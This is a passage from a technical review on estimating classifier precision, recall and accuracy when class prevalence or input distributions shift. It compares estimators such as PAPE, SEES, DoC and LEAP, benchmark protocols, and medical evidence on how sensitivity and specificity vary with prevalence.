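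Knowing the true prevalence narrows the range of possible accuracy, but it leaves more uncertainty about precision and recall, the measures that matter most. If exactly 100 of the 10,000 cases are positive and the classifier flags 585, accuracy must lie between 0.9315 and 0.9515, whatever kind of shift occurred. Precision could be anywhere from 0 to 0.171, and recall anywhere from 0 to 1.

Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, reached a similar conclusion from the statistics of mixtures. He compares covariate shift with a slightly weaker version of label shift, which fixes only the likelihood ratio of each input. Covariate shift can always reproduce the target inputs exactly. The weaker label shift can too, whenever maximum likelihood gives a prevalence strictly between 0 and 1. If label shift holds, a simple formula connects the two prevalence estimates:

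covariate shift estimate = (1 − R²) × source prevalence + R² × label shift estimate

R² is the variance of the calibrated scores on the source data divided by π(1 − π), where π is the source prevalence. It is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one. In the running example it is 0.724, which gives 0.276 × 50% + 0.724 × 1% = 14.5%, the figure in the table. The two estimates converge as the classifier improves.

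When the inputs are only weakly related to the class, the two estimates can be very far apart. Tasche gives the example of an invented mortgage portfolio, divided into bands by loan size relative to property value. Last year's loss rates in the bands imply an overall loss of about 2.5%. This year, the share of lending in the riskiest band, where the loan exceeds the property's value, rises from 10.3% to 13.3%. The predicted loss is 2.8% under covariate shift, but 7.1% using maximum likelihood under an assumption of the label shift type. The bands explain little of the variation in losses (R² is only 7.7%), so if a change in losses is what moved the bands, even a small change in the bands implies a large change in losses. Tasche suggests computing both estimates when the direction of cause is unclear, to gauge the range of outcomes. This is sensible, but the true loss can lie outside that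 range if both assumptions fail.

The same obstacle applies to methods that return a set of possible classes for each case instead of just one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without target labels, no method can guarantee that small sets contain the true class often enough for every class, unless we assume some restriction on P(Y | X) in the target data.

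### Methods for covariate shift and mixed shifts

An analyst with good reason to expect covariate shift can use PAPE, the successor to CBPE that recalibrates the classifier's scores on reweighted source data. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) get the weights by training a second classifier to tell target cases from source cases. If this second classifier gives a source case the probability h of coming from the target, the case's weight is h / (1 − h) times the ratio of source cases to target cases.

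Reweighting helps when cases with the same score have different risks. Suppose that half the smokers in the source population are heavy smokers with a 15% risk of lung cancer, and the others have a 5% risk. A classifier that gives all smokers the same score and flags them has a precision of 10%. If only a fifth of the target's smokers smoke heavily, precision falls to 7%. CBPE would still estimate 10%, but PAPE gives heavy smokers a weight of 0.4 and light smokers 1.6, and estimates 7%. This requires data on how much each person smokes.

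Białek and colleagues prove that the error in PAPE's accuracy estimate is at most the calibration error of its scores on the target. Their bound for precision uses the calibration error of the flagged cases alone. In the running example, under label shift, the source scores have an average calibration error of 0.135 over all cases, but the precision estimated from them is 0.947 when the true value is 0.154. In tests on US census data, covering 959 combinations of data set and model, PAPE estimated accuracy, AUROC and F1 better than all the methods it was compared with. The models were trained on 2015 data and monitored in 2017 and 2018.

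Class frequencies and features often change together. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose an assumption called sparse joint shift. The class frequencies and a small set of features may change in any way, but among cases with the same class and the same values of those features, the other features keep the same distribution. Label shift is the special case in which that small set is empty. In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but departing customers in a given state otherwise look as they did before.

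Under this assumption, unlabelled data can determine the shift if the remaining features still distinguish the classes. This fails if too many features are allowed to shift, and it can't work for the running example, where the flag is the only input. Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, fits a weight to each combination of class and shifted feature values so that the source inputs match the target inputs. It then computes accuracy on the weighted source cases and identifies the features that shifted.

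One test of SEES used Covid-19 test data. In the source data, 40% of both older and younger people tested positive. In the target data, this was raised to 80% of older and 50% of younger people. An older positive case therefore needs a weight of 2 and a younger one 1.25, but label shift allows only one weight for all positives. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, black-box shift estimation 26.3 and a covariate shift method 1.6.

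Chen and colleagues also tried shifts that had occurred naturally, between US states and between years. The table gives the typical error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the version of SEES designed for continuous features:

| Data | SEES | Black-box shift estimation | Covariate shift method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
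| Insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES is more flexible than black-box shift estimation, but it did slightly worse when only the class frequencies had changed, and its error usually grew as more features shifted. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) also identifies inconsistencies in the estimation algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution. Unlabelled data can't confirm the assumption of sparse joint shift.

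### What tests of label shift can detect

Several statistical tests are called "tests for label shift", but they check different things. Lipton and colleagues compare the classifier's predictions on source and target data. If label shift holds and the confusion matrix can be inverted, the distribution of predictions changes exactly when the class frequencies do. The test therefore assumes label shift and checks whether prevalence has changed. A fall in the flagged share from 47.5% to 5.85% would trigger it whether the cause was label shift or covariate shift. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) lists the test among ways to check whether an assumption is plausible, but warns that analysts can't verify either the label shift or the covariate shift assumption without target labels.

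Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, test the label shift assumption as far as unlabelled data allow. As in the matching methods, they find the mixture of source scores closest to the target scores. To judge whether label shift is plausible, they then simulate many data sets in which it holds and check how often chance alone produces a distance as large as the one that remains.

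This test can detect almost nothing for a yes/no flag, because any flagged share between 5% and 90% is a mixture of the example's two rates. Only shares outside that range count against label shift. The test can detect more with a finer score. In the three-bin example, 15% of source negatives and 20% of source positives had a middle score, so between 15% and 20% of cases in any mixture have one. If 30% of target cases had a middle score, label shift could not explain it.

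The test misses a violation of label shift if the target scores still look like a mixture of the source classes. Vaz and colleagues simulate source negatives with scores centred on 0 and positives centred on 2, then move the target negatives. The test usually detects the change, but not when the negatives are also centred on 2. All target cases then look like source positives, so the distribution fits a prevalence of 100% perfectly, although only 60% are positive. The bell curves of Garg and colleagues also pass the test, even if the real change was a covariate shift. A rejection is therefore useful evidence against label shift, but a pass is only weak evidence for it. Covariate shift has no comparable test, because it is compatible with any target inputs that also occur in the source.

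Target labels make real tests possible. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure how much each distribution has changed by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence of the joint distribution splits in two ways:

total = divergence of P(Y) + divergence of P(X | Y) = divergence of P(X) + divergence of P(Y | X)

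The divergence of P(X | Y) is zero under label shift, and the divergence of P(Y | X) is zero under covariate shift. In the running example, the divergence of P(X) is 0.43 under either explanation, while the total divergence is 0.64 under label shift and 0.43 under covariate shift. Without target labels, an analyst can calculate only the divergence of P(X). To test for label shift, Maia Polo and colleagues randomly swap cases between source and target within each true class and recompute the divergence. If label shift holds, the swaps do not systematically change it.

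A few labels are sometimes enough to tell label shift from covariate shift. In the example, 15% of flagged cases are positive under label shift and 95% under covariate shift. If an analyst labelled ten randomly chosen flagged cases and concluded covariate shift when at least six were positive, the chance of error would be below 0.2% under either shift. This test only distinguishes the two explanations, and under a mixed shift precision could lie anywhere between 15% and 95%. Labelling 100 randomly chosen flagged cases would estimate precision directly, with no assumption about the shift and a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points if precision is 15%.

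*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives a method for checking an already proposed correction, such as one based on domain knowledge, as labels arrive one at a time. "Anytime-valid" means that the error guarantee holds even if the analyst looks at the result after every label. The method can confirm that the correction is consistent with the data, but it doesn't estimate the size of the shift.

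A small labelled target sample can also improve the prevalence estimate. Vaz and colleagues average its share of positives with the estimate from unlabelled data, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. With 1,000 source negatives, the adjusted count in the running example has a standard error of about 0.85 percentage points. A random sample of about 140 labelled target cases would give an equally precise estimate without assuming label shift.

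Recall is the hardest measure to check directly, because the missed positives are spread among the unflagged cases. A random sample of 1,000 of the example's 9,415 unflagged cases would contain about one positive under label shift and about 95 under covariate shift.

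## Experiments that change class frequencies on purpose

Researchers who have labels can change the class frequencies, hide the labels and compare each estimate with the true value. Much of the evidence on the methods described so far comes from experiments of this kind.

### The artificial prevalence protocol

The standard design is the artificial prevalence protocol. Researchers set aside a pool of labelled cases, choose a prevalence and draw a test sample with that prevalence. For a sample of 1,000 cases at 10% prevalence, they draw 100 positives and 900 negatives at random from the pool. They repeat this at many prevalences, usually chosen uniformly between 0% and 100%, and average the errors. With more than two classes, they choose all the class shares at random, so that every combination adding up to 1 is equally likely.

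Drawing at random within each class leaves the distribution of inputs in that class unchanged, apart from chance, so label shift holds by construction. Experiments that use this protocol can show whether a method works under label shift, but not how often label shift occurs in practice. If the pool's negatives are all healthy volunteers, so are the negatives in every test sample, and the example classifier will appear to keep its specificity of 0.95 at any prevalence.

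A uniform choice of prevalence gives less than 1% positives only one time in a hundred, so few of the samples resemble the running example. Small pools also force some samples to repeat cases. Volpi and colleagues and Moreo both use a data set about the layout of printed pages, with 5,473 cases, 2.1% of them positive. They set aside 30% of it as the pool, which leaves about 34 positives. A sample of 100 cases at 90% prevalence needs 90 positives, so it must repeat some. If the classifier happens to do badly on those 34 cases, it does badly in every sample, so a thousand samples provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

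### What happens when nobody adjusts for prevalence

Godau and colleagues used a version of this design to measure the harm from ignoring prevalence shift in medical imaging. They collected 30 public classification tasks, covering X-rays, brain scans, microscope slides and endoscopy images among others, and trained a neural network on each. They tested every network on a balanced development set and then on increasingly imbalanced deployment samples. The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, ran from 1 to 10.

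The table gives the largest change Godau and colleagues found in each measure between the balanced set and the deployment samples. In both columns the networks choose the class with the highest score. For the right-hand column, they first recalibrated the scores to the new prevalences with their weighted affine scaling.

| Measure | Original scores | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
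| F1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Recalibration makes accuracy less stable, but a change in accuracy can be a gain. For example, a network that can't tell two classes apart has an accuracy of 0.50 on balanced data. When one class is 10 times as common as the other, good recalibration makes the network choose the common class every time, which raises its accuracy to 10/11, or 0.91. That change of 0.41 is as large as the largest one in the table, even though the network still can't tell the classes apart.

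Recalibration also improved the decisions, lowering expected cost by 25% on average compared with the same networks without it. Godau and colleagues gave every error a cost of 1 in this test, so this means a quarter fewer errors. A clinic would not necessarily prefer the result. In the running example at 1% prevalence, choosing the likelier class from the corrected scores flags nobody. Errors fall from 5.05% of cases to 1%, a much larger reduction than 25%, but recall falls to zero.

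As the theory predicts, temperature scaling alone did not keep the scores calibrated as the imbalance grew, while weighted affine scaling kept the calibration error close to zero up to an imbalance ratio of 10. Expected cost, calculated with the new prevalences, also reliably predicted performance on the deployment samples. This result follows from the theory, because random resampling preserves the error rates within each class. Godau and colleagues describe some of their findings as experimental confirmations of theory.

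The theory could not establish how exact the prevalences have to be. The researchers repeated the experiments with slightly wrong prevalences, drawn at random around the true values, and the benefits remained. But they never estimated the prevalences from the unlabelled images, which is often the hardest step. Errors from that step are not always slight. The adjusted count, for example, can turn a prevalence of 1% into an estimate of 0% or 2.4%.

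They also checked whether researchers make any such correction. Of 53 studies published between January 2020 and early March 2023 that used one of the same data sets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions, and Godau and colleagues infer that these studies chose the class with the highest score. The count covers research papers, not deployed products, and a group may recalibrate without reporting it. Godau and colleagues returned to the subject in a 2025 journal article, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, which Moreo cites for using prevalence estimates to recalibrate a classifier.

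### Estimators that do not know the prevalence has changed

Unlike Godau and colleagues, who gave their method the new prevalences, Flühmann and colleagues tested estimators that get only the classifier's scores. They trained a model to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays from a collection where 38% of the images show it. They then drew sets of 1,000 test images at prevalences from 5% to 95%, with 50 sets at each, and compared the estimates from five estimators with the model's true performance.

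The versions of ATC and DoC did best at the original 38%, and their estimates drifted from the truth as the prevalence moved away from it. CBPE was accurate only where the scores had a low calibration error. The errors also depended on the measure:

| Estimator | Balanced accuracy, recall, specificity, AUROC | Accuracy, precision, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ATC and DoC, with the desired measure in place of accuracy | Best | Poor, above all for precision and F1 |
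| CBPE, and versions of ATC and DoC that estimate the confusion matrix | Worse, and they drift with prevalence | Best, but still with large errors |

The running example shows why the simple versions look good on measures that don't depend on prevalence. DoC starts from the source value and subtracts the fall in average confidence, which is 0.018 when prevalence drops from 50% to 1%. For recall it gives 0.90 − 0.018 = 0.88, close to the true 0.90. For precision it gives 0.947 − 0.018 = 0.93, but the true value is 0.154. DoC's estimate barely changes under the shift, which is appropriate only for a measure that label shift doesn't affect.

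When prevalence falls, the confusion-matrix versions do lower their precision estimates, but by too little. They also lower their recall estimates, although actual recall has not changed. CBPE makes the same two errors on the bell-curve version of the example.

All five estimators failed because they rely on a link between a score and the chance of being right, and label shift breaks that link. Flühmann and colleagues tried temperature scaling in preliminary tests and found no conclusive improvement. They did not test an offset for the new prevalence or a rescaled confusion matrix, so their result counts against uncorrected scores but leaves open whether corrected versions would work. They recommend that hospitals run a separate check for distribution shift alongside any monitor based on such estimators.

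### Estimators built for label shift

Volpi and colleagues ran the largest test of methods that do correct for prevalence. They used 29 two-class and 24 multiclass data sets from a public repository, with five kinds of classifier, and drew 1,000 samples of 100 cases from each data set. Each method predicted the classifier's accuracy on every sample.

O-LEAP, which solves all the equations of the confusion matrix together, had the lowest average error, both with two classes and with more than two. Its advantage depended on a good prevalence estimate. When Volpi and colleagues replaced their quantifier with a plain count of the predicted classes, the errors grew markedly. When they supplied the true prevalences, the errors shrank only a little, so the quantifier was not the main source of error on these data. The remaining error is due to chance. In a sample of 100 cases at 50% prevalence,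 the example classifier's accuracy varies by about two percentage points on average, even for an analyst who knows its sensitivity and specificity exactly.

The size of the shift mattered as much as the method. With little or no shift, reporting the accuracy from the source data unchanged was often the best choice. In the two-class tests, ATC and a version of CBPE became steadily worse as the shift grew, while DoC and the LEAP methods stayed fairly stable. With more classes, every method got worse under large shifts, and the version of LEAP that uses the adjusted count worsened the most.

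In this comparison, Volpi and colleagues recalibrated the scores with LasCal before applying CBPE. LasCal is designed for label shift, but it was not the best correction available. Moreo describes it as a form of temperature scaling, which can't turn a score of 0.5 into 0.01. In his calibration tests under label shift, LasCal ranked well ahead of Platt scaling fitted on the source data but behind expectation-maximisation, which does shift the log-odds. Expectation-maximisation became unstable when combined with LasCal, probably because it needs scores calibrated for the source and LasCal calibrates them for the target.

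DoC's good result is surprising, since its direct version fails under label shift. These tests used the version that learns a regression from changes in confidence to changes in accuracy. Moreo trained it on samples drawn from the source data with the artificial prevalence protocol, so the training samples had the same kind of shift as the test samples. In the two-class case, this training works because average confidence and accuracy are both linear functions of prevalence under label shift, so each is a linear function of the other. In the running example, the regression would learn that accuracy rises by 1.4 points for every point that confidence falls. When confidence falls from 0.925 to 0.907, it predicts an accuracy of 0.9495, which is exactly right.

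DoC did much worse when Volpi and colleagues predicted F1 on two-class data. They suggest that a regression has difficulty with F1 because F1 is a non-linear measure. DoC was still the strongest of the older methods, but every LEAP method beat it on most of the data sets. On several data sets, DoC also stopped improving once the samples reached a certain size, while O-LEAP went on improving up to 10,000 cases. However, DoC was more accurate for large samples on a data set of poker hands.

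Kivimäki and colleagues argue that tests should use batches as small as those a monitoring system receives, because a method that does well on tens of thousands of cases may vary too much on a few hundred. Volpi and colleagues' results support this argument. For samples of 500 cases, they recomputed each estimate on 500 resampled versions of the sample and used the spread as the confidence interval. The average errors were small, but the intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. O-LEAP's intervals were narrower than DoC's and missed the true accuracy more often.

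Some of this was predictable. Resampling the unlabelled cases shows how the estimate varies with the sample, but it treats the sensitivity and specificity measured on the source data as exact. The page-layout data had about 40 labelled positives for measuring sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.90 would have a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Tasche found the same problem in simulations of prevalence intervals that leave out the uncertainty of the source data. Volpi and colleagues do not report a version that resamples both the source data and the unlabelled cases.

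### Testing each method under the wrong shift

Moreo compared methods for calibration, quantification and accuracy prediction under label shift and covariate shift. For label shift, he used the artificial prevalence protocol on ten two-class data sets. For covariate shift, he used film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. He trained a language model on reviews from one site to tell positive from negative, then tested it on mixtures with a growing share of reviews from another site.

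The rankings nearly reversed between the two settings. The quantification methods that did best under label shift were among the worst under covariate shift, where simply counting flags usually beat them. Averaging the scores was the best of the established quantification methods on the reviews, even though it overestimates the running example's prevalence more than fourteenfold under label shift. Moreo concludes that analysts need to be fairly sure of the type of shift before choosing a method, and calls for more research on detecting it.

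The pattern was weaker for accuracy prediction. The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of Moreo's label shift tests and one of his covariate shift tests. It also gives each method's average rank over all tests of each kind (lower is better).

| Test | Source accuracy, unchanged | ATC | DoC | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: page layout, logistic regression | 32.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
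| Label shift: red wine, logistic regression | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Label shift: yeast, naive Bayes | 27.3 | 15.9 | 22.6 | 32.5 |
| Covariate shift: Yelp to Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 11.3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| Average rank, label shift (11 methods) | 7.15 | 5.65 | 4.17 | 4.05 |
| Average rank, covariate shift (14 methods) | 6.18 | 5.03 | 4.70 | 6.13 |

Under covariate shift, LEAP was hardly better than assuming that nothing had changed. DoC came close to the top in both settings, although it could not be trained on examples of covariate shift, because that would have required labelled reviews from the other site. Under label shift, the gap between the first two rows comes from the classifiers' behaviour rather than the quality of the methods. The wine data are almost balanced, and a classifier trained on them tends to be about equally accurate on both classes, so its overall accuracy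 hardly depends on prevalence. The page-layout data have 2.1% positives, and a classifier trained on them misses many positives, which barely lowers its accuracy until positives become common.

In the yeast row, LEAP's estimate was off by 32.5 points, worse than with no correction, even though the protocol guaranteed label shift. The classifier was naive Bayes, which is known for badly calibrated scores, and the prevalence estimates for this combination were also poor, with expectation-maximisation off by 51 points on average. Even when label shift holds, assuming it does not help much if the classifier's output carries little usable information about the class.

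In Moreo's covariate shift experiments, the best quantification method by a clear margin was an adaptation of TransCal, a calibration method, although it had the worst average rank under label shift. The three review collections are all perfectly balanced, so every test mixture contained about 50% positives. A method that always estimated 50% would have been off by only about 2.5 points, the chance variation in samples of 250. Under label shift, the same fixed estimate would be off by 25 points on average, and TransCal's errors there ranged from 15 to 24. TransCal may have done well on the reviews mainly because it pulls estimates towards 50%. A better test of covariate shift would use collections whose class frequencies differ.

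### When the inputs within each class also change

Real changes in class frequencies often come with changes in what the cases look like. Relaxed label shift is a shift in which the class frequencies can change freely and the distribution of inputs within each class can change to a limited extent. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) built *RLSbench*, a benchmark of relaxed label shift with more than 500 pairs of source and target data drawn from images, text and tables. The source and target inputs differ in each pair, and the target's class proportions vary.

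*RLSbench* tested 13 popular methods for adapting a classifier to unlabelled target data and found that changes in class proportions made them fail more widely than researchers had known. The methods did better with two additions, which were balancing the classes during training according to the classifier's own predictions and then adjusting the classifier to an estimate of the target's class frequencies. Under large changes in class proportions, these additions often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, and they had almost no effect when the proportions stayed the same. The gain suggests that an estimated prevalence can be useful even when label shift holds only roughly. But *RLSbench* measures the adapted classifier's accuracy, and a prevalence estimate good enough to improve decisions may still be too rough to predict precision.

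Later work tested performance estimates under mixed shifts. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (October 2026) evaluates MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction for each predicted class. One test used small photographs in ten classes, corrupted in 95 ways. The most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The validation data were balanced, so restricting the corrupted test images to the two classes rarest in training changed the class frequencies as well as the images.

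Separate corrections for each predicted class reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 percentage points. The paper presents this as robustness to label shift, but an estimate that is off by 22 points on average is of little use. One of the stronger variants had an error of 2.8 points on the corrupted images with all ten classes present, and 14.3 points with only the two rarest. These corrections don't solve the problem, because a new prevalence changes how often each predicted class is right.

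A test on photographs of skin lesions comes closer to ordinary medical practice. The model learned from a collection in which 67% of the images show ordinary moles, and MOVAL estimated the model's performance on seven other collections. Moles make up 34% of the images in one of them and 99% in another. MOVAL's combined accuracy estimate was off by 3.9 points on average. Averaged over the lesion types, its estimates were off by 23 points for sensitivity, 23 for F1 and 19 for precision. A hospital that checked only the accuracy estimate could therefore miss large errors in the estimates for the cancers.

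The October paper advises users to treat the precision estimate as only an indication, and to confirm it with a modest labelled sample, when prevalence differs between validation and use or when the positive class is very rare. The reason it gives is that only the cases the model flags can be used to calibrate precision. A more basic reason is that precision depends on prevalence.

Flühmann and colleagues also compared three chest X-ray collections from different hospitals without resampling them. The estimators' accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 percentage points on new images from the collection a model had trained on, and by about 5 points on the other two collections. CBPE's errors were much larger for recall than for accuracy, and it failed badly for precision and F1, which they link to poor calibration. They did not measure how the collections differ, so their results can't separate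 the error caused by prevalence from the error caused by differences in the images.

### Where the experiments agree and what they leave out

The experimental results match the theory on the main points. Uncorrected scores give misleading estimates of precision and F1 when prevalence changes. Corrections that use the new prevalence help a lot if label shift holds and the classifier separates the classes reasonably well. If prevalence has not changed, or if the shift is of a different kind, the same corrections help little and sometimes do harm.

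Most of this evidence concerns accuracy, which is the easiest measure to predict at low prevalence. In the running example, moving from 50% to 1% prevalence changes accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and precision by 79. An estimator with a 2-point error in accuracy would look excellent in the benchmarks, but its estimate of precision could still be useless.

These experiments also mostly leave out rare classes. With two classes, the largest imbalance in Godau and colleagues' tests corresponds to a prevalence of 9.1%, where the example classifier has a precision of 0.64, compared with 0.154 at 1%. Flühmann and colleagues stopped at 5%. A sample of 100 cases at 1% prevalence contains one positive, so Volpi and colleagues' samples are too small to measure recall there. To measure precision at 1% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, researchers would need about 580 flagged cases, which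 the example classifier produces from about 10,000 cases. Few of the public data sets in these benchmarks have enough distinct negatives for a sample that size.

The artificial prevalence protocol also resamples each class as a single block. Several of the two-class data sets are larger problems reduced to one class against the rest. The iris data, for example, contain three species of flower, and the two-class task is to decide whether a flower belongs to a particular one. When researchers raise the prevalence of that species, the other two keep the same proportions to each other. In use, those proportions might change, which could change the false positive rate, as it could for the bank's mixture of messages that are not complaints. A benchmark could include such changes with little extra work by drawing the shares of all the original classes at random and then merging the classes.

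## Observations of tests and classifiers in real use

Hospital patients are not a random sample of each class. A specialist clinic sees a higher share of sick people than a village practice because other doctors refer patients to it, and these referrals can also change the characteristics of both the sick and the healthy patients it sees. Researchers often study the same medical test in many places, so medicine has a long record of checking whether sensitivity and specificity stay the same between settings.

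### Sensitivity and specificity in thousands of studies

Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 diagnostic test studies from 552 meta-analyses, each of which pools studies similar enough to combine. They left out case-control studies because researchers choose how many sick and healthy people take part in them, so the prevalence doesn't reflect any real population. They grouped the remaining studies by prevalence, first into quarters within each meta-analysis and then into fixed bands, and compared the higher groups with the lowest. The table gives the odds of a correct result relative to the lowest group.

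| Studies compared with the lowest group | Odds of flagging a sick person | Odds of clearing a healthy person |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of prevalence | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third quarter | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest quarter | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| Prevalence of 26–50% | 1.38 | 0.65 |
| Prevalence of 51–75% | 1.60 | 0.42 |
| Prevalence above 75% | 1.98 | 0.28 |

In every row, sensitivity was higher and specificity was lower where prevalence was higher. If a test had the running example's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 in the lowest-prevalence quarter, these ratios would give it a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.90 in the highest. The share of healthy people it flags by mistake would double from 5% to 10%.

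For a classifier validated at 50% prevalence and used at 1%, the ratios apply in reverse, so the example's sensitivity would drop to about 0.87 and its specificity would rise to about 0.967. Its precision would then be 0.21, instead of the 0.154 expected under label shift. The 0.21 is rough because the lowest prevalence band extends up to 25% and the ratios are averages over all kinds of medical tests.

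An earlier and much smaller analysis, of 23 meta-analyses with 416 studies, also found lower specificity at higher prevalence, but no consistent pattern for sensitivity. The association was statistically significant in only 8 of the 23, but it could be large. In a review of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% at a prevalence of 25% to 98% at a prevalence of 82%, while specificity fell from 97% to 58%. Such differences can affect treatment. If a patient has a 30% chance of a clot, a positive scan raises that chance to 89% if the doctor uses the likelihood ratio estimated for a prevalence of 30%, but to only 73% if the doctor uses the ratio for a prevalence of 57%.

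The two analyses agree that specificity falls as prevalence rises, but not on how much. If specificity is 0.95, a ten-point rise in prevalence lowers it to 0.94 by the earlier estimate and to 0.90 by a second model that Murad and colleagues fitted, with prevalence as a continuous variable. Half of the studies had 157 patients or fewer, so the individual figures are noisy. A clinic can take the direction as a warning, but these averages are too uncertain to use for correcting any particular test.

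### Explanations that leave the test unchanged

A larger share of sick people can't by itself change how a test behaves on each of them, so something else must connect prevalence with accuracy. In *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, a letter to the journal, readers replied that this association should have been expected. They defended the standard teaching that the stage of a disease can affect sensitivity but specificity should stay the same across settings. For example, a home pregnancy test becomes more sensitive in the days after conception.

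Their first objection is that the 6,909 results come from different tests for different conditions, and that a study of blood clots in the lungs has no logical connection to a study of a stomach infection. This objection is stronger against the fixed bands than against the quarters, because Murad and colleagues defined the quarters within each meta-analysis.

The letter also points out that a low-prevalence setting requires a very high specificity. If doctors or manufacturers respond by choosing stricter thresholds where a disease is rare, sensitivity will rise and specificity will fall with prevalence, even if the scores within each class stay the same. In the bell-curve version of the running example, an operator at 1% prevalence who wants half the flags to be right gets a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.993, compared with the 0.90 and 0.95 reported at 50%. This objection also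 applies within a meta-analysis if its studies used different thresholds.

Errors in the reference standard, the method that decides who is truly sick, can also produce the pattern. Murad and colleagues mention that such errors make a test look worse than it is, and that the effect may shrink as prevalence rises. A calculation shows that the effect does shrink for sensitivity but grows for specificity. Suppose the example classifier has a true sensitivity of 0.90 and a true specificity of 0.95 in every setting, and the reference standard is wrong for 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, independently of the classifier's errors.

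| True prevalence | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent sensitivity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Apparent specificity | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

At 10% prevalence, about a third of the people whom the reference standard labels as sick are healthy. The classifier correctly leaves most of them unflagged, but each one counts as a miss. At 90% prevalence, about a third of the people labelled healthy are sick, and the classifier's correct flags count as false positives. Developers of image classifiers often take their labels from radiologists or pathologists, who also make mistakes, so the classifiers' sensitivity and specificity can appear to change with prevalence in the same way.

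### How a spectrum of severity changes both rates

The most widely cited explanation is that the patients really do differ. Doctors call this the spectrum effect, and Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin explain how it arises in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016). Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Measurement error rarely matters for a person far from the cut-off but can easily put a person close to it on the wrong side. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the share of people in each class who are close to the cut-off.

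In an invented example with four groups, the chance that the test flags a person depends only on the person's true glucose, and in the same way in both populations.

| True glucose | Chance of a flag | Share of the community | Share of clinic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the cut-off | 1% | 90% | 35% |
| Just below | 30% | 7% | 15% |
| Just above | 70% | 2% | 15% |
| Well above | 99% | 1% | 35% |

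Prevalence is 3% in the community and 50% in the clinic. Only a third of cases in the community are well above the cut-off, compared with 70% in the clinic, so sensitivity is 0.80 in the community and 0.90 in the clinic. Among healthy people, 7% in the community and 30% in the clinic are just below the cut-off, so specificity is 0.97 in the community and 0.90 in the clinic. Murad and colleagues also found higher sensitivity and lower specificity where prevalence was higher.

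An analyst who assumed label shift and applied the clinic's figures to the community would predict a precision of 0.22, half the true 0.44. The adjusted count would be even further off, with an estimated prevalence of about −5%, because the test flags 5.4% of the community, less than the 9.7% false positive rate measured in the clinic. Negative estimates are usually set to zero, which here would imply that no one in the community has the disease.

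The example satisfies the label shift assumption for four classes but not for two, because the test behaves the same within each glucose group and only the sizes of the groups change. If the clinic had recorded how far each patient was from the cut-off, the analyst could have reweighted the four groups separately. The analyst couldn't estimate the new group sizes from the yes/no results alone, because the share of patients flagged is a single number and can't determine four sizes, but a finer measurement might make this possible.

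Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a bell curve of true values and moved its centre, which varied prevalence from about 2% to about 50%. Sensitivity and specificity changed by up to 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. The shape of the distribution also affected the results. At 20% prevalence, the same test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% with the single bell curve, but 98% and 99% with a distribution that had separate humps for healthy and sick people.

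Comparing patients recruited from a hospital ward with people who are clearly well produces a distribution with two humps. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. The second tested a general population and reported a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report and 50% by the second.

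The label shift assumption overestimated precision here, whereas it underestimated precision in the glucose example. An analyst who knows only that prevalence will fall therefore cannot predict whether a label shift calculation will be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The analyst also needs to know how the researchers recruited both classes.

*The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) cites several statisticians who object to treating sensitivity and specificity as "universal constants" and prefer to model each patient's probability of disease directly from the test result and other characteristics. This helps when those characteristics explain why the groups differ. But such a model assumes covariate shift, meaning that patients with the same test result and characteristics have the same probability of disease in every group. An epidemic raises that probability, so the model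 would be wrong.

### An electrocardiogram model in a second hospital

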